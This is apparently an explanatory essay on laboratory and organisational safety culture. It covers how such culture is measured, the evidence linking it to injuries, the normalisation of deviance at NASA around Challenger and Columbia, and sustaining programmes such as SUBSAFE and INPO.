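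In the earlier flight-deck calculation, stopping was worthwhile above a one in 1,000 chance of danger. Suppose that annoying her supervisor is as bad for the student as 50 needless halts. When this is added to the calculation, she will stop only if the chance exceeds about one in 20 (51/1,000), and will let many real hazards pass.

Even everyday rudeness can stop people from raising safety concerns. Chassin and Loeb cite a 2004 survey of more than 2,000 health workers, mainly nurses and pharmacists, about how they dealt with doctors and others who prescribed drugs. The most common forms of intimidation were unreturned calls, condescending language and impatience with questions. Among those who experienced intimidation, 39% had asked someone else to raise a safety concern with the prescriber, and 67% had tried to settle a doubt about a drug order without contacting the prescriber.

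A written policy does little to make students more willing to stop work over a safety concern. A principal investigator can make stopping easier by halting her own work in front of the group over a small doubt, and by thanking the first student who stops work over a false alarm. The group can also agree on a short pause that anyone may call without giving a reason, since "Can we wait two minutes?" is easier to say than "This is unsafe." Someone outside the group must be able to protect a student whose supervisor retaliates.

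Greene and colleagues describe an experiment that may help with supervisors who discourage dissent. Researchers wanted laboratories to adopt formal policies on the order of authors' names on papers. In early trials, some principal investigators pressed their staff, intentionally or not, to keep quiet, so the researchers recruited junior members to help lead the discussions. Four months later, members of these laboratories were much more likely to say that they used a formal policy. Discussing authorship is less risky for junior staff than discussing a professor's carelessness, so the method needs to be tested on safety problems before laboratories rely on it for them.

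### A realistic order of steps

An organisation that tried to introduce all of this at once would probably fail. Chassin and Loeb ask readers to imagine a hospital where everyone suddenly starts reporting every error and unsafe condition, which would overwhelm the people who have to fix them. The same would happen in a university department where 200 people each reported one problem a week and the safety staff could fix only 20 a week. After ten weeks there would be 1,800 unsolved problems, and most people would have concluded that reporting is pointless.

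They therefore describe four stages for each of 14 components, which cover leadership, safety culture and methods for improving everyday processes. The table summarises two of the safety culture components, identifying unsafe conditions and strengthening defences, and adds a possible equivalent for a university department.

| Stage | Hospital | University department |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | Analyses only events that harmed someone | Reviews only accidents that cause injuries |
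| Developing | Tries out near-miss reporting in a few areas | Two volunteer groups record near misses for a term |
| Advancing | Staff in many areas report unsafe conditions, and managers rank weaknesses for repair | The department head ranks the reported faults and pays to fix the worst |
| Approaching | Staff routinely report near misses and hear what was done, and managers look for weaknesses in advance | Groups test procedures for weaknesses before starting new work |

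A hospital moves from one stage to the next through a loop of trust, reporting and improvement. Staff report a problem because they trust their managers, the managers fix it and tell them so, and this makes the next report more likely. A department should therefore begin with as many reports as it can act on, then expand.

Chassin and Loeb based the model on published research, expert advice and their own experience, and refined it with leaders from seven hospitals. The plan is reasonable, but they knew of no hospital that had become highly reliable in everything it did, so they called the last stage "approaching".

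The model suits a university or a large institute better than a single research group. If a quarter of a group's members leave every year, only about 42% of the original members remain after three years (0.75³), and the model's later stages may take longer than that. Aircraft carriers coped with faster turnover, but they had the support of the Navy's permanent ranks and schools. A university can assign the slow work, such as fair disciplinary rules and promotion criteria, to long-term staff. A group can run the loop on a smaller scale, with a technician or laboratory manager keeping the record of near misses and taking each newcomer through it. Repairs need to be quick, because a student on a one-year contract will not learn to trust the system if a response takes 18 months.

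### Users who stay only a few days

Synchrotrons, which produce intense X-rays, and spallation sources, which produce neutrons, host scientists from many countries who come to use their instruments and leave within days. One synchrotron in France receives about 9,000 of these visitors a year. *Safety education at research facilities with radiation sources and short-term facility users* (Ek, Eriksson and Borell, 2024) is based on interviews with 20 people at three facilities, the French synchrotron and two in Sweden, one of which was still under construction.

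Visitors usually take an online course lasting 30 minutes to two hours, often slides followed by a multiple-choice test they can retake if they fail. They then receive practical training at the instrument. Interviewees said that visitors regarded the online course as "a necessary evil" and tried to finish it quickly. Radiation specialists with little training in teaching wrote much of the material, which tested facts and rules more than the ability to assess a risk. Ek and colleagues did not interview current visitors, though most of the staff they spoke to had used similar facilities.

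One recommendation is to teach safety together with the use of the instrument, because visitors are eager to learn how to run their experiments. The staff who receive them also serve as role models. A visitor who sees the instrument scientist check a radiation monitor before opening a door learns both the procedure and that people at the facility follow it. The facility can also tailor the training to each experiment, since it already reviews the safety of each proposed experiment before granting time on the instrument.

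Design can reduce how much a visitor has to learn. The newer Swedish synchrotron gives users less freedom to rebuild the experimental stations than its predecessor did, and uses colours to mark objects that they must not move. This limits scientists' flexibility, but it protects visitors who are tired from an overnight flight and have forgotten much of the safety training. After the experiment, users fill in a feedback form that asks, among other things, whether they felt safe. The facility has only a few days to ask them, and newcomers may notice hazards that the permanent staff no longer see.

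## Can culture be measured, and does improving it prevent accidents?

A synchrotron that asks departing visitors whether they felt safe is running a very short safety climate survey. Dov Zohar, of the Technion in Israel, developed an early full-scale survey in 1980, and researchers have since written many more. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) counted 35 surveys in the studies they compared for *Safety Climate and Injuries*. The 29 they could obtain had between three and 69 items.

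### What the instruments can detect

In a climate survey, employees rate statements such as "My supervisor lets us fall behind schedule to fix a hazard", and researchers average the answers across a workgroup or a whole organisation. The statements usually cover managers' commitment, supervisors' support, co-workers' habits, training and time pressure. Zohar and Luria (2005) argue that surveys should capture the policies people see in practice rather than the organisation's declared policies. For example, laboratory staff may all agree that a safety policy exists, but they learn how much priority it has when a grant deadline is a week away.

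An average score can hide disagreement within a group. Ten people will average 3.5 out of 5 if half of them rate their group 3 and half rate it 4, but also if five permanent staff give a 5 and five students give a 2. The students may be the ones handling the chemicals. For this reason Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, accepted an average of individual answers as a group's climate only if its members largely agreed. Small research groups are also harder to survey, because a student in a group of six may suspect that the professor will recognise her answers. A university can protect her by pooling answers from several groups, but then it can't tell which group has the problem.

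Assessors of nuclear safety culture supplement questionnaires with interviews, focus groups and observation, which can reveal some of the assumptions a questionnaire misses. For example, an assessor who sits in on a planning meeting may notice that nobody mentions an alarm that has been faulty for months. An international working group has adapted the IAEA's method for biology, according to ASPR's *Biosafety Resources*. The group's *Culture of Biosafety Biosecurity Self Assessment Framework* starts with a survey and suggests focus groups and interviews for areas where the answers point to weaknesses. Interviews, focus groups and observation take much more time than a questionnaire, and two assessors may interpret the same meeting differently.

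Organisations can also use their records as indicators. According to UC Davis' *Existing Terminology Used for Classifying and Discussing Laboratory Safety Cultures*, laboratory safety staff use the term "lagging" indicators for counts of accidents and injuries, and "leading" indicators for measures taken beforehand, such as training or the use of checklists. Overdue repairs and the time taken to close a safety action are useful leading indicators because they depend on what managers did rather than on opinions of those managers.

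These indicators can still mislead. The average time to close an action usually leaves out actions that are still open, so a department that fixes 90 easy faults in three days and ignores ten dangerous ones will report an average of three days. The department would learn more from the share of all faults still open after 30 days, sorted by severity. Somebody also has to check a sample of the repairs in person, because people can sign off work that nobody has done, as two employees at Los Alamos did with their inventory.

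| Instrument | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Climate survey | Shared views of what managers and supervisors put first | Assumptions nobody notices, and anything people are afraid to write |
| Interviews and focus groups | The reasons behind survey answers | What people hide from an assessor or from one another |
| Observation | Differences between the rules and daily practice | Rare events, and habits people drop while someone is watching |
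| Near-miss reports | Particular hazards, and people's willingness to report them | Events that nobody noticed or dared to report |
| Overdue repairs and time to close an action | Whether managers act on known problems | Unrecorded hazards, and repairs that exist only on paper |
| Injury counts | Frequent, visible harm | Concealed injuries, and the risk of a rare catastrophe |

### Why a safer laboratory can report more mishaps

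A university's own figures, like the official accident counts, can make its safer laboratories look worse. If laboratory A reports 30 of its 40 mishaps in a year and laboratory B reports 5 of its 50, B looks six times as safe.

Comparisons over time are misleading in the same way. If B adopts A's habits the following year, its mishaps fall to 40 and its reports rise from 5 to 30. The university will see reports increase sixfold in the year the laboratory became safer. If it judges B's director by the number of reports, the director has a reason to discourage staff from reporting.

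A second count that does not depend on staff reports can help. Suppose an inspector checks B's waste records, first-aid supplies and broken equipment and finds ten mishaps, only one of which staff had reported. If staff report about one in ten of all mishaps, B's five reports suggest a total of about 50. At A, the inspector finds eight mishaps, six of them already reported, so A's 30 reports suggest a total of about 40 (30 × 8/6). These estimates are rough, especially for B, where only one mishap appears in both counts. They will also be too low if staff tend to report the mishaps that an inspector finds most easily.

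The same problem affected the hospital study in which better-led units reported more errors. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, compared eight units in two teaching hospitals, expecting better-led units to have fewer drug errors. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reviewing charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days across the units. Staff separately rated their unit and its nurse manager.

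Units whose managers were rated better at coaching tended to have more detected errors. The rank correlation was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Edmondson then separated the errors by how they were found. For errors known only from voluntary reports, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. For errors that investigators also found in the charts, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. We would expect this pattern if good managers mainly made people more willing to report errors.

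Another researcher, who did not know the error rates, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. A nurse who had made a mistake in one of the stricter units said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001).

Edmondson studied only eight units and could not separate the errors people made from the errors that were detected, so her study does not show that the open units were safer. A low error count does not prove that a unit is safe either. Chassin and Loeb warn hospital leaders against treating an absence of reports as good news, because it usually means that intimidated staff are not recognising or reporting hazards.

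### Do groups with better climates have fewer injuries?

Christian and colleagues statistically combined 90 studies of workplace safety in a meta-analysis and corrected the correlations for the unreliability of the questionnaires.

| Relationship | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and safe behaviour | 0.49 (15,327 people) | 0.51 (598 groups) |
| Climate and accidents or injuries | −0.14 (27,639 people) | −0.39 (421 groups) |

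A negative correlation means that better climates went with fewer accidents. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in accidents that climate statistically accounts for, which is about 15% between groups but only 2% between individuals. Part of the difference is probably due to chance, since one person's injuries in a year are mostly luck, while a group has more injuries to count. A view the whole group shares is also more likely than one person's opinion to reflect something real about the workplace.

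Most of these studies compared workplaces at a single point in time, which leaves at least three other explanations for the link. One is that the same people often supplied both measures. At the individual level, 92% of the measures of behaviour and accidents were self-reports, so someone who likes the job may rate everything well. This does not fully explain the group-level result, because the correlation was stronger for injuries in medical or official records (−0.42) than for self-reported injuries (−0.21, from only two samples). Official records also miss injuries, and Beus and colleagues cite a federal audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of American workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported. If workers in poor safety climates report a smaller share of their injuries, the true link is stronger than the measured one.

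Dangerous work is another possible explanation. Roofers are likely to have more injuries than accountants however good their managers are. They will also rate their workplace as less safe if the questionnaire asks about the danger of the job, as many do. Beus and colleagues found that questionnaires with more items on matters other than policies and practices, such as the risk of the job, correlated more strongly with past injuries. Some of the apparent effect of climate therefore comes from the danger of the work.

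The remaining explanation is that injuries change the climate. A crew that has watched a colleague break an arm will probably think less of its managers. Many studies had compared people's answers about climate with injuries from the months before, which cannot show that climate came first. Beus and colleagues separated these from studies that counted injuries afterwards. Past injuries predicted a group's climate slightly better (−0.29) than climate predicted later injuries (−0.24). With only ten samples of one kind and eleven of the other, the difference is too small to matter, and both effects are probably real.

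A correlation of −0.24 is modest but could still be useful. If half of all groups had a poor climate and half had above-average injuries, roughly 62% of the poor-climate groups would have above-average injuries, compared with 38% of the others. The strength of the relationship varied widely between workplaces, and in some it may not exist. The most dependable predictor of later injuries was whether staff thought managers were committed to safety (−0.30).

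### Changing what supervisors do

Experiments are a better guide to whether improving the climate makes work safer. In an experiment Zohar published in 2000, workers wore hearing protection more often and had significantly fewer minor injuries after their supervisors changed how they dealt with safety. Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, described three attempts to change how supervisors monitor and reward safe behaviour. *Managerial Support and Feedback Consequences on Behavioral Safety Maintenance* reports that these took place in an oil refinery and two food-processing factories, and that the results were similar to those of the 2000 experiment.

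A later experiment assigned supervisors to two groups at random, so the groups were probably similar at the start. In *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, Zohar and Polachek (2014) asked seven to nine workers per supervisor about their most recent conversation with that supervisor. Supervisors in the experimental group then received two individual feedback sessions on how much they included safety in their daily talk about production. A supervisor might learn, for example, that he mentions output every day but safety only before an inspection. The control group received no feedback.

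The project measured 14 experimental and 14 control workgroups eight weeks before and after the intervention. Two safety experts audited the groups without knowing which had received the feedback. In his conference slides, Zohar (2014) concluded that changing supervisors' messages can improve safety climate. He also noted an unexpected result on the questionnaire about workers' behaviour and attributed it to the project's methods.

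This study gives better evidence of cause than any of the correlations, but only about climate and everyday conduct. With 28 groups followed over a few months, it was far too small to detect a change in serious accidents. It also does not show whether the supervisors responded to the content of the feedback or to the attention, because the control group received neither.

A university could run a similar experiment with principal investigators, asking students what their supervisor last said about the work. Many groups have fewer than seven members, so a supervisor might guess who said what. The university could reduce this risk by collecting answers over several months and giving the supervisor only a summary.

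### High-reliability programmes in hospitals

Hospitals have tried harder than most organisations to become HROs, but Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021) knew of few studies that had directly tested whether HRO principles improve patients' outcomes. They believed their study, *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, was the first to do so using Chassin and Loeb's four-stage model.

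Researchers invited 95 American children's hospitals to rate themselves on leadership, safety culture and methods for improving processes. Forty-nine responded, and 25 had usable data. The researchers added up a year of serious harm in eight categories, including bloodstream infections, falls and harm from drugs, and divided the hospitals into four groups by the total. They also accounted for staffing and the number of beds.

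Safety culture scores among these hospitals ranged from 10 to 20, and each additional point was associated with 37% lower odds of being in a worse group for harm. The margin of error was wide, from 5% to 58% lower. The total HRO score was not significantly related to harm, and neither were the scores for leadership or process improvement.

The result for safety culture is encouraging, but it could be due to chance. The researchers ran four main tests. If none of the scores were related to harm and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would still be about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). With 25 hospitals, they could also easily have missed real effects in the other three tests.

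The measures were also open to bias. Hospitals scored their own culture, probably generously. They also used different methods to find harm, and those that searched actively would have found more. A hospital that overrates its culture may also search less actively for harm, which could produce the same result even if its patients were no safer.

The study also found more recorded harm in hospitals with more registered-nurse hours per patient. The nurses are unlikely to have caused it. Hospitals with sicker patients need more nurses, and more nurses may also notice more harm. Such differences make it hard to compare hospitals fairly, and they could distort the study's results for culture too.

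Specific practices have better support. Randall and colleagues cite several studies in which hospitals reduced particular harms, such as bloodstream infections from catheters, by reliably following a "care bundle", a short set of proven precautions. They regard these studies as early proof that HRO principles can work in health care. That may be too generous. The studies are stronger evidence for the precautions than for HRO theory, because a hospital can adopt a good routine for inserting catheters without deferring to expertise or becoming preoccupied with failure.

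### What researchers have measured in laboratories

Evidence from research laboratories is thinner. For *The Culture of Biosafety, Biosecurity, and Responsible Conduct in the Life Sciences* (2018), Perkins and colleagues searched four databases for work published between 2001 and early 2017. They found 4,031 publications and read 326 in full. Many discussed one element of culture, such as leadership or management systems, but few connected the elements. The review found limited information on how to measure culture or on whether training and similar efforts improve it.

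Perkins and colleagues advised biologists to learn from nuclear safety, high-reliability organisations and research on responsible conduct in science. Those fields can supply tested questionnaires and useful ideas, but much less proof that a better culture prevents serious accidents.

One of the studies in Christian and colleagues' meta-analysis surveyed 920 people in university laboratories. It compared their views of the safety climate with how often they said they did more for safety than the rules required, so it provides little evidence about accidents. Ek and colleagues cite research in university laboratories that linked better safety climates to safety training and the presence of a safety manager. They also cite a review that described research on university laboratory safety as still at an early stage. A 2025 survey, *Unmet Expectations*, asked life scientists at one major research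 institution what responsibility they thought they had for managing biological risks.

Keckler (2019) describes a repeating cycle in which CDC laboratory staff reported hazards in a questionnaire, and the agency then analysed the risks and designed remedies. Later surveys gave a qualitative indication of whether the remedies had worked and also revealed new hazards. This is a sensible way to run a laboratory because each survey leads to remedies. It is less useful for testing those remedies, because staff may stop reporting a hazard once they are used to it.

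*Biosafety and Biosecurity Challenges Facing Veterinary Diagnostic Laboratories in Lower-Middle Income Countries* covers checklist assessments of 11 veterinary laboratory centres in Thailand. Assessors visited most of the centres three times between November 2017 and February 2019, and after each visit the laboratories received a list of corrections to make. Assessors can tell from repeated visits whether a laboratory has closed its gaps, but they need a comparison group to estimate how many it would have closed without the visits.

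A university that introduces a programme in stages could get a comparison group at little extra cost. If it can train only 20 of its 40 research groups this year, it can choose them by lottery and train the rest next year. Inspectors who do not know which groups have been trained can then visit all 40 unannounced and check for problems that can be found without relying on anyone to report them, such as expired chemicals, unlabelled waste and missing lab coats. This would test whether the training changes daily practice, but not whether it prevents a disaster.

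### Why catastrophes cannot validate a culture score

Catastrophes are too rare for the most direct test of a culture score, which would be to check whether laboratories with high scores have fewer catastrophes.

Suppose a laboratory with a poor culture has a catastrophic accident once in 1,000 years on average, and a good culture halves the risk. Researchers who follow 100 laboratories of each kind for ten years should expect an average of one catastrophe in the poor group and 0.5 in the good group. If accidents happen independently, the good group will have fewer in only about 47% of such studies. The groups will tie in 35%, usually because neither has any, and the good group will have more in 18%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, researchers would need about 70 catastrophes across both groups, which means following each group for nearly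 50,000 laboratory-years.

Waiting longer would not solve the problem, because cultures change, and a climate score from this year may be of little use in predicting an accident in 2050. Beus and colleagues found that a group's score predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over longer periods, although the studies followed groups for an average of only nine months.

Researchers can instead test each step by which culture might prevent accidents. Christian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between an individual's view of the climate and safe behaviour, and of −0.31 between safe behaviour and accidents. If climate affected accidents only through behaviour, its correlation with accidents should be about 0.49 × −0.31, or −0.15. They found −0.14, which fits the theory well, but the accidents were mostly ordinary workplace injuries. BP's injury rate was falling before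 the Texas City explosion, so fewer ordinary injuries may not mean a lower risk of catastrophe.

A laboratory can get more relevant evidence by testing the defences meant to stop a mistake from becoming a catastrophe. The safety office might occasionally place a harmless tube with incomplete sterility papers among those awaiting shipment and see whether anyone stops it. If staff catch all of 30 such tubes, the laboratory can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten. This assumes that staff do not know about the test and treat the tubes like any others, and the result covers only a failure that somebody thought to test.

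## Why does a good culture decay, and what sustains it?

A laboratory whose staff account for every test tube this year may lose track of one in five years, even though nobody decided to be less careful. The best-documented decline of this kind happened at NASA, which lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in 1986, then lost Columbia in a similar way in 2003.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

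Two solid-fuel rocket boosters helped lift each shuttle. Morton Thiokol built them in sections and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. On 28 January 1986 the rings in one of Challenger's joints failed, hot gas burned through the booster's wall, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch. The night before, Thiokol engineers had warned that cold weather might affect the rubber.

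A presidential commission concluded that managers under pressure of schedule had ignored their engineers and broken NASA's rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan believed this too when she began her research. As Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls, she changed her mind after 13 months, when she examined the three most controversial violations and found that NASA's rules allowed all of them. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) drew on an archive of more than 122,000 pages and followed the decisions about the boosters from 1977. She found a repeating cycle:

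1. **An anomaly.** After a flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring. The design allowed no erosion, so they treated it as a sign of danger.
2. **An analysis that accepted it.** They worked out how much erosion a ring could survive and classed the damage as an "acceptable risk".
3. **A safe flight.** The next shuttle came back, which seemed to confirm the analysis.
4. **A wider limit.** When worse erosion appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted and not with the original design.

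Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing bad has yet followed. At one point the erosion had reached a third of a ring's radius. Officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because a ring in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep. The physicist Richard Feynman compared this to a new bridge that cracks under its expected load in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. He argued that if the crack goes a third of the way through a beam, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed.

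In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights, and hot gas got past the first O-ring seal to the second. Engineers realised they needed to test how cold affected the seals, but they thought such weather was unlikely to return to Florida, so they put off the tests.

A year later it was cold again. Thirty-four people discussed the launch by telephone for two and a half hours, and Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C). NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but this time they had to show that it was unsafe, and they lacked the data because nobody had done the tests. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, voted without the engineers and reversed the recommendation. Nobody spoke when a NASA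 official asked whether anyone had anything to add.

Much of what later looked like rule-breaking was routine at the time. NASA required engineers to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable, so the words "acceptable risk" appeared in the paperwork for parts all over the shuttle. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the project manager waived it before every later flight. The Challenger commission thought he had ignored the constraint. At NASA, however, a constraint required an extra review and a waiver was the signed record of that review, so more rules of this kind would have produced more signed records.

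Senior managers knew about the erosion, but they saw only a summary of the case for accepting it. At the lowest level of the flight review, participants argued for a day over thick packages of charts. At the top level, the presentation was two pages long, lasted ten minutes and no longer included the contradictory data.

Vaughan's account is persuasive because she relied on what people wrote before the accident, without hindsight, but it may excuse them too readily. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who objected most strongly to the launch, told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He and his colleagues had seen the danger despite working in the same culture, so that culture did not determine everyone's judgment. Her point about rules also has a limit, because the extra review might have stopped a flight if somebody with no launch date to meet had held the power to waive the constraint.

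### How little a clean record proves

Before Challenger, 24 shuttle flights had returned safely. Feynman found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The record of other rockets suggested a much higher risk. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable failure rate for mature designs. If each flight carries a 1 in 50 risk, the chance of 24 flights without a loss is 0.98²⁴, or about 62%. The shuttle had two boosters, so if each had a 1 in 50 risk of failure, the risk per flight would be close to 1 in 25.

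| Risk of loss on each flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 50 | 62% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |

For someone who initially thought the managers' and engineers' figures equally likely, 24 safe flights should have raised confidence in the managers' figure only from 50% to 56% (1 ÷ 1.79). The eroded rings were far more informative than the safe landings because they showed that the boosters were not working as designed.

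NASA later estimated that the risk had been about 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, according to a *Florida Today* article quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011). At those odds, the chance of 24 safe flights was only about 7%, so NASA was either very lucky or later overestimated the risk.

### Rasmussen's invisible boundary

Vaughan explained how one group came to accept one fault. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed a more general mechanism in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured people at work as free to move within three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if they cross the first, the work becomes more than people can manage if they cross the second, and somebody has an accident if they cross the third.

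Work can become less safe without anyone being careless. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do the job to avoid exhaustion. Both pressures tend to move the work closer to the point where accidents happen. People also vary how they work from day to day, and they keep the variations that save time or money.

Staff can see their budgets and feel their workload, but they usually cannot see how close they are to an accident. Hazardous sites have several defences, so a lapse in one has no immediate effect. Suppose a laboratory makes ten dangerous errors a year and has three independent defences, each of which stops 90% of them. It will average one accident a century. If one defence lapses, the average rises to one a decade, but about nine years in ten will pass without an accident. Staff may well conclude that the abandoned precaution was unnecessary.

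The boundary also depends on what other people do. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traced the accident to choices made in several places, including carrying excess passengers, overloading trucks, pushing to leave on time and transferring the ship to a port that required a different docking procedure. Each choice made sense to the people responsible for it, but they could not easily see how it would combine with the others.

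Rasmussen developed the model partly by working backwards from disasters, so it does not show how many organisations face the same pressures and stay safe. The pattern is at least common. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 33 studies that found similar drift in five industries.

His model also helps explain why some remedies wear off. People may use up a wider safety margin, as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. A safety campaign counters the pressure to cut costs only while it continues, so in his view the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end". He had more hope for making the boundary visible and letting people practise near it. A chemist could mark on the thermometer the temperature above which cooling can no longer stop a reaction, and students could practise emergency cooling with a harmless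 liquid.

### Columbia and the failure to learn

After the Challenger accident, the presidential commission asked NASA for a safety office that was independent of its programmes and had direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up a headquarters office within months but did not give it that authority, and the programmes still funded the safety staff who oversaw them. Government auditors criticised this in 1990, and it had not changed by 2003.

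The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA later came to accept foam strikes as it had accepted O-ring damage. The shuttle was not designed to be hit by insulating foam breaking off its fuel tank, but as this kept happening without disaster, NASA came to treat the damage as routine maintenance. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers classified the event as less serious than similar earlier ones, then postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's next flight.

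After Challenger, NASA began labelling familiar problems "in-family" so that staff could concentrate on unfamiliar ones. This reform made matters worse because foam strikes were familiar and so received less attention.

After foam struck Columbia's wing, engineers asked for military cameras to photograph the damage. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" but did not explain how, and the engineers could not show that the wing was in danger without the photographs. They had to rely on a computer model, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Their 40-minute briefing had become a three-minute item by the time it reached the managers running the mission. The accident investigation board thought that if one manager had said, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed," it would have made a difference.

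The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called NASA's safety culture "reactive, complacent, and dominated by unjustified optimism". NASA had told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem, but the investigators found that this was not so in practice. One safety manager held four overlapping roles and had to give an independent assessment of his own work. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy a shuttle and its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

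Vaughan largely wrote the chapter in which the board draws its comparison with Challenger, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so the comparison is not independent support for her theory. The waivers and funding arrangements are separate evidence, and they show that NASA had not made its safety staff independent.

The board found high-reliability theory useful for describing the culture NASA should have. It also accepted Perrow's warning that extra layers of protection can create new ways to fail. Its main remedy was to shift power to an independent safety authority, meaning a safety function that can block work and does not report to the people responsible for schedule or output. This authority would set the technical requirements and decide when to allow exceptions.

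It held up the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme as a model, along with two other organisations:

- **Naval Reactors** runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and had accumulated 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, and it records the reason for every technical requirement, so a newcomer can find out what a rule is for before proposing to drop it. If nobody disagrees with a decision, managers must look for the objections themselves. Since 1996 it had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 people, while NASA made little use of its own accidents in training.
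- **The Aerospace Corporation** checks military rockets from design to launch and certifies to the US Air Force that each is ready. About 2.9% of the launches it checked failed, against 14.6% of commercial ones. The rockets and payloads may have differed too, so the checks need not account for the whole gap.

NASA strengthened its independent engineering checks after Columbia and flew 22 more shuttle missions without a loss before retiring the fleet in 2011. This record is weak evidence of improvement, because even with a 1 in 50 risk of loss per mission, the chance of completing all 22 safely was about 64%.

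### SUBSAFE

In April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people on board. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. The shipyard had tested 145 of about 3,000 similar joints and found roughly 14% below standard. At that rate more than 400 joints might have been faulty, but nobody made the yard test the rest before the dive.

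The Navy started SUBSAFE two months later and limited how deep its submarines could dive until each had passed a new certification. The programme covers only keeping water out and recovering from flooding. This narrow scope helps it last, because a shipyard can list every part that matters and nobody can plausibly argue that a leak is acceptable.

For each of those parts, the yard must produce objective evidence, such as a measurement or test result that someone else can verify. A valve without its test record does not pass, even if an experienced engineer is sure it is sound. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the submarine to sail, the reverse of what happened before both shuttle accidents.

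The programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, can relax a requirement only if the technical authority that owns it and a separate body that checks compliance both agree. Waivers are rare. Auditors regularly inspect shipyards and suppliers as well as individual submarines. Every year, staff, including people born decades after the Thresher was lost, hear again how it happened.

SUBSAFE's record is better evidence than 24 shuttle flights. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost another 15 in the next 45 years. It lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and had not completed SUBSAFE certification. Submarine design and training also improved over this period, so the reduction in losses was not all due to the programme.

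An audit is only as reliable as its evidence. A metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state falsified strength tests on steel for Navy submarines for decades, and pleaded guilty in 2021. An auditor who only reads certificates will miss a convincing forgery, so someone has to repeat a sample of the tests.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The American nuclear industry instead keeps up the pressure through peer inspections. Nine months after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect each plant, traditionally about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies, who know how a control room should run and can recognise bad habits that an outsider would miss.

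INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grades, but at a private meeting the industry's chief executives learn how their plants compare. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face the others, and the company may also pay more for insurance, because the industry's insurer takes the grades into account.

The other executives care because an accident at one plant would harm them all. Under American law, every reactor owner must contribute to compensation after a serious accident at any plant, and the contribution can exceed $100 million per reactor. Another meltdown might also have turned the public against the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

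Confidential grades encourage managers to be frank with inspectors, but outsiders cannot check whether the grades are right. INPO and the federal regulator also both missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. No American reactor has melted down since 1979, but the regulator tightened its own rules in the same period, so nobody can say how much INPO contributed.

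### What is hard to copy

SUBSAFE relies on formal authority and INPO mainly on embarrassment and money, but both have outsiders keep inspecting the plant or shipyard in years when nothing goes wrong, and those inspectors do not gain from finishing the job early. Both programmes also remind staff of a particular disaster, which gives them a reason for precautions that would otherwise look excessive. Scott Sagan's evidence of secrecy and rivalry in the nuclear forces shows that military discipline alone does not produce a good safety culture.

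| What sustains the programmes | In a university | In a fast-growing company |
|---|---|---|
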